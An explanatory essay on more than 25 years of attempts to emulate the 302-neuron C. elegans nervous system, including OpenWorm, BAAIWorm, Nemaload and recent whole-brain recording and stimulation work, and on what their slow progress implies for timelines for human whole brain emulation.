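# What attempts to emulate the C. elegans worm show about timelines for whole brain emulation

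## The worm, its wiring diagram and what would count as an emulation

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. Its nervous system has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain, and biologists have had a wiring diagram of it since 1986. A laptop is powerful enough to run a model of that size, but no one has built one that specialists accept as an emulation of the worm's nervous system. In 2025, an essay in the magazine Asterisk still described the problem as open after more than 25 years of attempts. Models have improved since the first attempts, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes one of the most elaborate as a model of a specific kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

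The gap matters outside worm biology because some forecasters treat it as evidence about a much larger project, the emulation of a human brain.

### Simulation and emulation

The standard account of that project is *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The idea is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They took the word "emulation" from computer science, where a program emulates a machine by reproducing its low-level functions. They use "simulation" for a model that reproduces outward results and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description.

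Sandberg and Bostrom give a stricter version in a footnote. Suppose a brain has a state x(t), which changes under inputs I according to a rule f, and which produces outputs O through a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as the brain's f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition excludes models whose outputs are right only because someone chose a convenient G. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the definition is too strict, since even a three-neuron system can be chaotic, which makes small initial differences grow. They suggest a softer version in which the model's error need only stay below the brain's own noise.

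A recent experiment shows why the condition on F is worth having. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) joined the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically. They intended the result to be biologically meaningless, since worms have no legs. The network they trained was a G that could make almost any F look good.

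Researchers don't yet know how much detail the internal causes must include. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from high-level information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap expected success between level 4, a network of spiking neurons, and level 6, which adds ion channels, membrane voltages and the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Whole brain emulation is feasible only if there is some level below which finer detail stops mattering for behaviour.

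*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. If someone asked the model about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably produce a plausible but invented answer. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

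### How White and colleagues mapped the worm

The biologist Sydney Brenner picked *C. elegans* in the 1960s. He wanted an animal with convenient genetics, some interesting behaviour and a nervous system small enough to describe completely, synapse by synapse (Emmons 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). Its behaviour turned out to be richer than Brenner expected. The worm backs away from a touch on the head, follows chemical gradients towards food, and learns to seek temperatures at which it has eaten before.

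The worm's neurons communicate through two kinds of junction. At a chemical synapse, one cell releases a transmitter that acts on another, and at a gap junction, current passes directly between two cells. White, Southgate and colleagues mapped these junctions in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986). They embedded worms in resin, cut them into slices about 50 nanometres thick and photographed the slices under an electron microscope. They then followed the neurons through about 8,000 prints, labelling them by hand. They looked for every synapse twice, once from each partner cell, and rechecked any they had found only once.

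White had first tried to do the tracing by computer, but the laboratory's machine had 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the job. The work took 15 years, from White's arrival in 1969 to the finished manuscript. The result was a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through what kind of junction. It contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, where neurons meet muscle.

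The map combines slices from several worms. No single run of slices covered the whole nervous system, so White and colleagues joined four overlapping runs. The standard diagram is of the hermaphrodite, but one run came from a male (males have 383 neurons) because the team had no hermaphrodite slices for a stretch of the body. Later accounts often describe a composite of five worms, but the fifth run, from a larva, served only as a check.

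Biologists have revised the map since. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009) judged the published diagrams inaccurate and incomplete, and assembled a new one from the old materials and new micrographs. WormAtlas' *Nervous System* page now gives about 6,400 chemical synapses, 900 gap junctions and 1,500 neuromuscular junctions. The traced paths of the neurons proved more accurate than the synapse counts. Emmons reports that biologists found only one tracing error when fluorescent proteins let them see neurons in living worms.

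Even the number of neurons varies slightly by source. Zanichelli and colleagues count 300, possibly because they exclude the two CAN cells, which make no synapses with other neurons, though Varshney and colleagues list a third such cell, VC06. The difference doesn't affect the argument about timelines.

A more serious complication is that synapses vary between worms, although White and colleagues described the structure as essentially invariant and the set of neurons is the same from one animal to the next. *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species* notes large variability across ten *C. elegans* samples, but these came from several stages of development, so some of the variation must reflect age. *Emergence of clustered synapses during the development of a nervous system* compared genetically identical adults, so age cannot explain its finding that only about 40%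 of the clusters of synapses in one adult had a counterpart in another. The figure rose only to about 50% for pairs of neurons that share more than a few synapses. The 1986 diagram is therefore a good guide to the wiring of a typical worm, but not to the exact wiring of any particular worm.

### What the map leaves out

Even a perfect wiring diagram of a particular worm would not give a modeller all the information needed. Emmons points out that electron micrographs do not show a synapse's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. They do give some indication of strength, since larger synapses tend to be stronger, and a 2019 remapping of the worm scored each synapse by the number of slices it spanned. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth told the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who quotes the exchange in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), that the signs of many worm synapses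 were unknown. Stephen Larson, of the modelling project OpenWorm, replied that methods for finding them existed but the money to apply them was lacking.

A circuit of two neurons shows why this matters. Suppose neuron A outputs 1 when something touches the worm and 0 otherwise, and has one synapse onto neuron B, which contracts a muscle. In the simplest neuron model, B fires when A's output, multiplied by the weight of the synapse, exceeds B's threshold.

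- With a weight of +1 and a threshold of 0.5, touch gives B an input of 1, so B fires. Without touch the input is 0 and B stays silent. The worm contracts the muscle when touched.
- With a weight of −1 and a threshold of −0.5, B fires when nothing is happening, because 0 exceeds −0.5. Touch lowers the input to −1 and silences it. The worm relaxes the muscle when touched.

Both worms have the same wiring diagram, in which A connects to B, but they behave in opposite ways. A third worm, with a weight of +0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, would not respond to touch at all. The problem grows with the number of connections. Ten connections of unknown sign allow 1,024 different circuits, not counting differences in strength.

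The thresholds in the example represent a second group of unknowns, the electrical properties of each neuron, such as how much charge its membrane stores and how signals spread along its branches. Unlike the neurons in the example, most real worm neurons appear to respond with voltages that vary continuously rather than with all-or-nothing spikes.

Some signals bypass the wiring. White and colleagues warned in 1986 that certain peptide transmitters act over a considerable distance and so would leave no visible junction in a micrograph. Biologists now call this extrasynaptic signalling, and it is extensive. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work that identified 461 pairings between the worm's neuropeptides and the receptors they activate.

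Finally, the map is static, so it doesn't show what changes as the worm learns. Kaufman (2014) argues in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* that since worms learn without growing new neurons or connections, they must be changing the weights of their existing connections. According to the Asterisk essay, learning also alters the properties of the neurons themselves. In the two-neuron circuit, the worm would learn to ignore touch if the weight changed from +1 to +0.3, but the diagram would stay the same.

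The map is still useful. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston used the micrographs to pick out candidate touch neurons, killed them with a laser, and found that the worms no longer responded to a stroke from an eyebrow hair. They could trace the whole circuit for that reflex. The method worked less well in the nerve ring, the closest thing the worm has to a brain. Emmons writes that the connections there are so dense that a few steps lead from any neuron to nearly any other, and no clear circuits stand out.

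### The computing requirement

Computing power, by contrast, is a small matter for a nervous system this size. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts the usual cost of a digital neuron and its synapses at 1 to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. For the worm:

302 × 1 million ≈ 0.3 billion operations per second

302 × 10 million ≈ 3 billion operations per second

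The memory required is between 0.3 and 30 megabytes, which a laptop easily supplies. Schons says a modern laptop can run an insect-scale brain, one with a hundred thousand neurons or more.

The estimate depends on the level of detail, and Schons calls the computation needed per neuron open-ended. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single high-end graphics processor can perform about 100 trillion operations per second, so one processor would be enough even if the upper figure were 30,000 times too low. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), a paper about running worm models on a brain-inspired chip, lists the main barriers to large neural simulations as memory, latency, real-time execution, energy and the lack of complete biological ground truth. For a worm with 302 neurons, the lack of ground truth is the barrier that remains.

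### Two standards of success

Whether anyone has emulated the worm depends on what counts, and two standards are useful here because they check different things.

In the first test, which Kaufman proposed in 2014, researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in another. They would then scan both groups, build a digital copy of each worm, and present the copies with a simulated version of the stimulus. The copies would pass if each responded as its original did. Kaufman would count this as "good progress" and would also want the copies to be able to learn in a similar way.

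The test is hard to pass by chance. A model that relies only on the published connectome must give the same answer for both groups, so it will be wrong about one of them. Guessing, with a 50% chance of being right about each worm, would get all of ten worms right about once in a thousand attempts. To do better, the modeller has to get information from the individual animal. The test is therefore close to one for what Sandberg and Bostrom call individual brain emulation, where an observer who knew the animal could recognise it in the copy.

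The second standard is the "minimal brain emulation" of Zanichelli and colleagues, and it concerns what is inside the model. As they summarise it on the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the model must:

- cover approximately all of the neurons;
- respect an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single electrical unit;
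- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

The two versions of the report define "whole brain" differently. The threshold is 90% of the neurons in the full text, and 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume on the website. For the worm, that means 272 or 287 neurons, so a model that includes all 302 meets both thresholds.

Meeting these criteria only makes a model a candidate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness (how well the model's predictions match the living animal) as a separate measurement. The criteria also do not require learning, so a model with fixed weights could meet them all and still fail Kaufman's test. Conversely, a program could answer Kaufman's first question correctly without emulating anything, by finding some chemical trace of training in the scan and looking up the matching response.

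### The argument about timelines

Kaufman first drew the inference from worms to people in October 2011, in a forum post with the same title as the roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Kaufman wrote that the worm's wiring had been available for 25 years, and enough computing power for at least as long, yet nobody had uploaded a worm. Kaufman concluded that human emulation was probably centuries away. The version of the argument below makes the role of data explicit.

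1. The worm is the easiest case available: it has 302 neurons, a wiring diagram that dates from 1986, and computing needs that a laptop can meet.
2. Several groups have tried to emulate it and none has succeeded, mainly for want of functional data (measurements of what its neurons and synapses do in the living animal) and of neuron models that fit such data.
3. Emulating a human brain would take the same kinds of data and models, for about 86 billion neurons, in an organ that is far harder to observe.

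Human whole brain emulation is a long way off, and the shortage of functional data and neuron models limits it more than computing power does.

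## OpenWorm and other models built from the wiring diagram

Most attempts to model the whole worm have started from its wiring diagram. Modellers fill in the missing signs, weights and electrical properties by borrowing values from other animals or by searching for values that make the model behave properly. This approach has produced simulated worms that crawl, back away from a poke and steer towards food. It is much less clear whether any of them does so through the same mechanisms as a living worm.

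### The forerunners

In the late 1990s, the NemaSys project at the University of Oregon planned a complete model of the worm, with a body, every neuron and synapse, and all its senses. OpenWorm's history page lists four papers on parts of the model, but the NemaSys team never finished the whole. The Perfect *C. elegans* Project in Tokyo released an initial report in about 1998 and nothing more.

The Virtual *C. elegans* project at Hiroshima University got further. Around 2004, its researchers got a simulated worm to back away when poked on the head. They didn't know the weights of the worm's connections, so they used a machine-learning algorithm to find weights that would produce the retreat. Kaufman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, calls this step "kind of cheating", which seems fair if the goal is emulation. Because the weights were chosen to produce the retreat, the retreat is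 not evidence that they resemble a real worm's.

### How OpenWorm began

On 1 January 2010, the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. He addressed the tweet to the Whole Brain Catalog, a project that involved Stephen Larson, then a doctoral student in San Diego. A year later Larson put out a call for volunteers. Idili replied and brought in another engineer, Matteo Cantarelli, and the three agreed to start OpenWorm during a Skype call. Within weeks they had recruited Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin, two researchers in Russia who had already built a simulated worm called CyberElegans.

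Some specialists thought the effort was premature. Hayworth told Kaufman in 2011 that David Hall, who runs WormAtlas, advised against simulating the worm from existing data because so little of it covered how neurons and synapses function. Larson disagreed. He argued that a simulation could use placeholders for "known unknowns", such as whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory, until someone measured them, and that building one would show experimenters which measurements to make.

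*OpenWorm* (Szigeti et al., 2014) describes a general framework for producing a family of worm models with interchangeable parts, and says that a single definitive model is not the aim. *The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli et al., 2015) adds a long-term goal of reproducing the normal worm's behaviour in a variety of environments, as judged by a statistical standard. A model that met only this goal would be a simulation under Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, because the goal concerns outputs.

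OpenWorm relied on volunteers. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, count more than 90 contributors in 16 countries, with no central source of funding. A Kickstarter campaign raised $121,000 in 2014, and the project became a non-profit foundation in 2016. Many of the volunteers were professional software engineers, and tasks could wait months for someone with the right skills. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in 2021 Larson was still calling for an "Allen Institute for *C. elegans*" to bring the various specialists together in one organisation. OpenWorm's slow progress therefore reflects limited resources as well as the difficulty of the problem, which makes it weaker evidence about timelines than the same progress by a well-funded laboratory would be.

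### How the parts fit together

OpenWorm's simulation is a chain of programs. One of them, c302, generates a model of the nervous system from the connectome and data on ion channels, the pores through which charged particles cross a cell's membrane. It writes the equations for the neurons and muscles in NeuroML, a standard language for such models. Another program, Sibernetic, simulates the worm's body and surroundings as many small particles. A third, Geppetto, let users explore the results in a web browser.

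In the version that Sarma and colleagues describe, a run goes as follows:

1. The modeller sets the electrical activity of the neurons by hand.
2. c302 calculates how the body-wall muscles respond and how much calcium builds up inside them.
3. Sibernetic converts the calcium into force, contracts the muscles and works out how the body moves through fluid or gel.
4. The modeller compares the movement with videos of real worms.

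Because the modeller supplies the neurons' activity, a realistic wriggle is evidence about the muscles and the physics, but it provides little evidence about whether the nervous system would produce that activity by itself.

Signals in this chain ran only from the neurons to the body. In a living worm, movement also changes what the worm senses, which in turn changes its next movement. To reproduce that, OpenWorm needed a way to turn forces on the simulated skin into activity in sensory neurons, which the team was still developing in 2018. Without it, the model could not respond to touch, even though biologists had traced the real worm's touch circuit decades earlier.

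The electrical properties of the neurons were another gap. To learn how an ion channel behaves, a physiologist presses a fine glass pipette against a cell and records the current that flows at different voltages, a method called patch clamping. Sarma and colleagues found such recordings for only a small minority of the worm's channels, so they used data from related channels in other species for the rest. Volunteers digitised the curves in published plots, and an algorithm searched for parameters that reproduced them. Substituting other species' channels was a reasonable guess, since most worm channels have counterparts in vertebrates, but the worm's own channels may behave differently.

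It was also unclear how much detail the neurons needed. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) say this is why they designed their program, c302, to generate networks at several levels of detail. The simplest level uses cells that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, and the most complex divides each neuron into many electrical compartments. Sarma and colleagues wrote that the detail in the combined simulation so far was "inadequate for biological research".

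### The Lego robot

OpenWorm's best-known product is a wheeled Lego robot. In 2014, members of the project connected it to a simulated worm nervous system, and it moved back and forth and avoided objects although no one had explicitly programmed it to. The website Singularity Hub reported that a worm's brain had been uploaded, and the story spread to blogs such as SelfAwarePatterns (*worm brain uploaded into robot which then behaves like a worm*, 2014).

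The robot's builders set the weight of each connection to the number of synapses in the published connectome, so a neuron with three synapses onto another sent it a value of 3. They chose how to link this network to the robot's sensors and motors. A robot on wheels can do little except roll forwards or backwards and turn, so it will look competent as long as a signal from an obstacle reaches the motors with the right sign, and the builders' choice of links strongly affects whether it does. Larson was more cautious than the headlines, and estimated in 2015 that OpenWorm was only 20 to 30 percent of the way to where it needed to be.

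### OpenWorm in 2026

OpenWorm is still active, and its roadmap (2026) describes a working model with 302 neurons, 95 muscles and a body of about 100,000 particles. The neurons are all identical, with four kinds of ion channel taken from a model of muscle, and every synapse has the same baseline strength. The model covers the whole nervous system, as the minimal standard of Zanichelli and colleagues requires, but it doesn't represent different cell types, which the standard also requires.

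According to the roadmap, the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of those of real worms. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The standard run lasts 15 milliseconds, while a crawling worm takes more than a second to complete one wave of its body. The roadmap also lists the software that automatically checks movement as broken.

Fifteen years after Larson defended the use of placeholders, most of them are still in the model, and the body still sends no signals back to the neurons. OpenWorm has set a target of December 2026 for a worm that reverses when tapped on the head, but its roadmap lists that phase as "Proposed". That phase depends on an earlier one, targeted for September, which would replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct classes. A later phase would replace the uniform synapses with strengths fitted to recordings of brain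 activity.

Other researchers have nonetheless found the software useful as a ready-made network. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* reports running models from c302 at least 500 times faster on a brain-inspired chip than in conventional software. *Syn2Logic* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, uses the simplest c302 network as its "ground-truth specification". In *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can make scientific discoveries, the agents experiment on c302 by injecting current into neurons or cutting connections. None of this work tests c302 against a real worm, and a chip that matched c302 perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes.

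### BAAIWorm

The most elaborate model from this approach is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024. It reuses OpenWorm's neuron shapes, synapse equations and three-dimensional body, so Larson was at least right that a shared framework would help later modellers.

The model, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, contains 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long. The neurons have 14 types of ion channel in total. Zhao's team checked the models of five neurons against patch-clamp recordings from real ones. They gave each of the other 131 the parameters of a recorded neuron from the same functional group, such as motor neurons. OpenWorm criticises this shortcut in its roadmap, arguing that two neurons in the same group may have different channels.

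Zhao's team used an optimisation algorithm to adjust the model's synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium imaging of real worms, in which neurons glow as they become active. They did not hold the synapses strictly to what biologists know about each neuron's transmitter. To compare the model with the worms, they used correlations, which measure how closely two neurons' activity rises and falls together on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.076, and its square root, about 0.28, is roughly the size of a typical error. If two neurons in the living worm had a correlation of 0.5, an error of that size would put the model at about 0.22 or 0.78.

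That is a reasonable match for such a complicated model. But the algorithm had adjusted the synapses to reproduce imaging data, so the figure mainly measures how well the fitting worked. A harder test would be to predict the effect of an intervention not included in the fitting data.

BAAIWorm also simulates a complete feedback loop between the worm and its surroundings, which OpenWorm did not. The simulated worm senses its surroundings, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes what it senses next. It zigzags towards food, as real worms do. When Zhao's team removed synapses, gap junctions or the branches of neurons, the network's activity broke down and the worm moved forward less well.

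Neither BAAIWorm nor OpenWorm meets the minimal standard. BAAIWorm's neurons differ from one another and are more detailed than the point neurons the standard requires, but they make up only 45% of the nervous system, short of the 90% minimum. OpenWorm includes all the neurons but models them as a single kind. Neither could pass Kaufman's test, in which copies of individual worms must respond according to what each worm has learned, because neither uses any data from a scan of a trained worm.

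### The problem of fitting

A model with many adjustable parameters can often reproduce the same behaviour in many different ways. A small circuit shows how. Suppose a touch neuron A acts on neuron B with weight w₁, and B acts on a muscle with weight w₂. Each cell simply passes on its input multiplied by the weight, so a touch of strength 1 contracts the muscle by w₁ × w₂. An experimenter touches the worm and measures a contraction of 0.5. All of these circuits fit:

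| w₁ | w₂ | Contraction when A receives a touch of 1 | Contraction when B receives a direct input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 (the muscle relaxes) |

The experimenter could not learn which circuit the worm has just by touching it repeatedly. Recording B as well would help, but the kind of correlations used to fit BAAIWorm could not distinguish a w₁ of 1 from a w₁ of 0.5, because B rises and falls with A in both cases. Stimulating B directly would show which of the three circuits the worm has.

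The worm has thousands of connections, so a model of it can be wrong in far more ways. Neuroscientists have long known about this problem. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* includes a 2004 paper by Prinz and colleagues on how very different circuit parameters can produce similar network activity.

*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* distinguishes phenomenological models, which describe behaviour mathematically without being meant to reproduce biological mechanisms, from models tied more directly to anatomy and physiology. Fitting also blurs this distinction, because a fitted model can represent every neuron in the worm and still be closer to the phenomenological kind if the fitting, rather than the biology, determines what those neurons do.

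The digital sphinx, the worm network that walks in a simulated fly's body, is an extreme case. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues were already working on it in 2026 when the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and they released their results in response. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had joined a fly connectome to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

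Brunton's team used the same kind of training to make a model of the worm's nervous system control a simulated fly's body. They kept the worm network's parameters fixed and trained only the added networks that linked it to the body, rewarding them when the legs moved like a real fly's. The team argue that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's, since all the learning took place outside it.

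Reviewers for the journal eLife pointed out that they did not test this. Two reviewers also noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm network may have supplied a real rhythm that the added networks turned into steps. Getting visual navigation from the worm network might have been much harder. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training can make any network perform any task.

It does show that a model can walk realistically with the wrong nervous system inside, so realistic walking is weak evidence of emulation. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often correct models walk than incorrect ones. Suppose, for illustration, that training produces realistic walking in 95% of correct models and 90% of incorrect ones. Seeing a model walk then multiplies the odds that it is correct by 95/90, or about 1.06, which would raise even odds to a probability of about 51%.

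This objection applies less to BAAIWorm than to the sphinx, because Zhao's team fitted its synapses to neural activity as well as reproducing a behaviour. But one eLife reviewer argued that the warning should cover all trained models with many parameters, and BAAIWorm is one. Its removal experiments don't settle the matter, because removing connections from a network that was tuned as a whole will usually damage it, whether or not the original wiring was right. A better control, which the same reviewer proposed for the sphinx, is to shuffle the connectome. For BAAIWorm, that would mean fitting the shuffled network from scratch. If it then steered towards food just as well, the model's success would not depend on the real wiring.

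Brunton and colleagues think such a model becomes scientifically useful when its builders base it on detailed biological data and use it to make predictions that experiments could prove wrong. The reviewer who proposed the shuffled control agreed in principle, but pointed out that biologists often don't know which quantities to measure or how precisely. Another reviewer asked how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if they hadn't built it to be one. The two-neuron circuit suggests a way to check a model of the worm, which is to stimulate a single neuron in the model to predict how the others will respond, then stimulate the same neuron in a living worm.

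## Nemaload and the measurements it called for

While OpenWorm was recruiting its first volunteers in 2011, David Dalrymple, a graduate student at MIT, was planning a project called Nemaload to collect the data OpenWorm's model lacked. Dalrymple thought the connectome was of little help for emulation because it is like a circuit diagram with the component symbols rubbed out. An engineer could see that a wire joins two points, but not whether a resistor, a battery or a switch sits between them, and so couldn't tell what the circuit does.

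A fine enough scan of dead tissue, with the right stains, might contain the missing information, he wrote, but biologists didn't yet know which properties of neurons mattered, even in the worm, so they couldn't tell whether a scan had captured them. He proposed measuring a living worm instead.

### The plan

Dalrymple wanted to build an automated machine that would repeat a loop thousands of times:

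1. Stimulate one neuron with light. This relies on optogenetics, in which biologists engineer neurons to make a light-sensitive protein. Dalrymple planned to use a laser focused so tightly that only the protein at its focal point would respond.
2. Record how the other neurons react.
3. Fit a statistical model to all the reactions so far.
4. Use the model to choose which neuron to stimulate next.

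The last step distinguishes this plan from simply collecting a lot of data. For example, the three circuits in the earlier table respond alike to touch, so a program that compared their predictions would stimulate neuron B instead of testing touch again.

Choosing which neurons to stimulate becomes more important when they have to be stimulated in combination, because the worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs and about 4.5 million trios. At one stimulus every 30 seconds, a machine running continuously would take 16 days to test every pair and more than four years to test every trio.

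The worm suits this approach in some ways because it is transparent and easy to engineer genetically, and individuals are nearly clones of one another. But its round body bends light like a lens. Dalrymple expected clever optics and software to overcome such problems. A reader commenting on *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* (2012), which Dalrymple posted under the name davidad, pointed out that success would also put a rough upper limit on the computing power emulation needs.

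Dalrymple later described the final goal as uploading worms that had learned different behaviours and showing that the simulations reproduced those behaviours. Kaufman proposed essentially the same test in 2014.

### The forecasts

Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years. When another commenter on the forum LessWrong asked for probabilities, he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by 1 January 2020. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021) reprints both figures. A different commenter, who reasoned that new PhD students are usually far too optimistic, gave a 90% chance of no whole brain emulation of the worm by 2015.

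The Brier score measures how far such forecasts were from what happened. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete functional simulation by June 2014 | 76% | No | 0.58 |
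| Complete functional simulation by January 2020 | 99.8% | No | 0.996 |
| No whole brain emulation by 2015 | 90% | Correct | 0.01 |

Dalrymple declined to write down a formal test of success, saying he would judge by whether the result satisfied him. His forecasts were still wrong, because he had stopped work long before 2020 without producing a simulation of any kind.

Dalrymple left a 24% chance of missing the 2014 date but only a 0.2% chance of missing the 2020 one, which implies that even if he missed the first, he saw less than a 1% chance (0.2/24) that the problem would still be open in 2020. He divided the 0.2% into 0.16% for the worm being too hard to solve by then and 0.04% for some event that disrupted neuroscience or civilisation. He agreed that the estimate was probably an instance of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but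 didn't lower his confidence. He also didn't account for the possibility that the money would run out and nobody would take over.

### Why Nemaload stopped

Nemaload received on the order of $10,000 from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and then on the order of $100,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Dalrymple put the full budget at about $1 million, and says Thiel lost interest in seeing the project through. He later wrote that he wouldn't have had to cancel it if he'd had $1 million at the start. The end date is slightly uncertain. Asterisk gives 2012, but Dalrymple says the period when almost nobody worked on the problem began in 2014, so there may have been some activity in 2013.

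More money might not have been enough. Dalrymple admits he was overconfident about how easy the project would be with the microscopes and machine learning of 2012. The GCaMP6 family of brighter calcium sensors, which made fast imaging practical, arrived between 2013 and 2015. SCAPE, a microscope that scans a living sample with a slanted sheet of light, arrived in 2015.

He says he was even more overconfident that others would carry on. By his account, very little work was done towards a worm-uploading machine from 2014 through 2017. Once or twice, an undergraduate intern in the MIT laboratory of Edward Boyden, a pioneer of optogenetics, looked into it for a month. Dalrymple guesses that this made up 3 to 8% of the world's effort. If he is right, the world put between one and six person-years into the problem over those four years.

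Dalrymple's explanation is that the project was a bad career move for an academic. It needed advances in at least six areas at once, from worm genetics to automated experimental design, while most scientists specialise in one. Partial results would be hard to publish, because a worm biologist interested in a particular circuit can study a handful of neurons more cheaply. Even complete success would mainly have shown that neural activity somehow encodes learned behaviour, which most neuroscientists already believe. The worm is also a poor model of human brain disease, and research on such disease attracts much of the funding.

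This is one participant's account, and Dalrymple (who signs as Davidad) says he can't be sure why Boyden's laboratory didn't assign anyone to the work full-time. He moved on to work closer to AI safety but still wishes more neuroscientists were trying to understand the whole worm.

### Recording a moving worm

Researchers eventually began to make the measurements Nemaload needed. Calcium imaging is the main method of recording many neurons at once. It uses an engineered protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises in an active neuron. For decades the alternative was patch clamping, which is more accurate but, according to Asterisk, can record only about three neurons at a time. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* describes the first whole-brain calcium imaging in the worm as covering about 100 neurons in an animal that couldn't move.

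Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded more than 60 freely crawling worms. A motorised stage kept each worm's head under the microscope while a second camera filmed its behaviour. In a group of 14 worms recorded for 16 minutes each, they captured an average of 143 neurons per animal, a little under half of the nervous system. They also worked out which neuron was which in 40 recordings so they could combine results across animals.

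The activity of about 83 of the 143 neurons tracked at least one feature of behaviour, such as speed, head bend or feeding rate. Some neurons followed the worm's current behaviour, and others reflected its movements over the previous half-minute or so. Roughly 30% of neurons changed how they related to behaviour when the worm's state changed, so a model with one fixed set of relationships between neurons and behaviour would be wrong about many neurons some of the time.

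The recordings have limits that matter for emulation. The microscope scanned the head only 1.7 times a second, and the sensor sat in each neuron's nucleus, so the recordings miss signals confined to the neuron's branches. The recordings also show correlations but not causes. As Atanas and colleagues point out, a neuron that is active whenever the worm reverses may be driving the reversal or may be receiving a signal that the reversal is under way. An experimenter has to stimulate the neuron to find out which.

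### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Andrew Leifer, a physicist who had worked on controlling single worm neurons with lasers, shared Dalrymple's ambition. In Scientific American's *Single Worm Neurons Remotely Controlled with Lasers*, he said he hoped the technique would lead to a computer model of the entire nervous system, and compared that to "uploading a mind". *Simultaneous optogenetic manipulation and calcium imaging in freely moving C. elegans* (Shipley, Clark and colleagues, 2014) reports that his group could stimulate and record targeted neurons in a crawling worm.

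Doing the same across the brain required a new strain of worm. The light that makes the calcium sensor glow must not also trigger the light-sensitive protein, and every neuron needs plenty of both proteins, but such high levels can kill the animal. *TWISP* (Sharma, Randi and colleagues, 2024) describes a strain built to meet these demands. Dalrymple said in 2021 that he had found no publication that combined full imaging with controlled stimulation of single cells, and Leifer's group published one in 2023.

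For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues immobilised 113 worms and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm. That allows at most about 9,000 stimuli in total, which is the scale Dalrymple had in mind. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310 (6%). About 11% of these connections were inhibitory. The 6% is a lower bound, because the statistical test was strict and many pairs were too noisy to classify. A response can also travel through intermediate neurons, so the atlas measures the total effect of one neuron on another, not the strength of a single synapse.

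To see how much the wiring diagram could have predicted, Randi and colleagues built a model from it, using synapse counts to set the strengths of connections and gene expression to infer their signs. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the model's R² for response size was below zero, meaning it did worse than guessing the average response for every pair. The model's assumptions could explain some of this, so the team let an algorithm choose the best signs and strengths for the existing connections. The agreement improved but was still poor.

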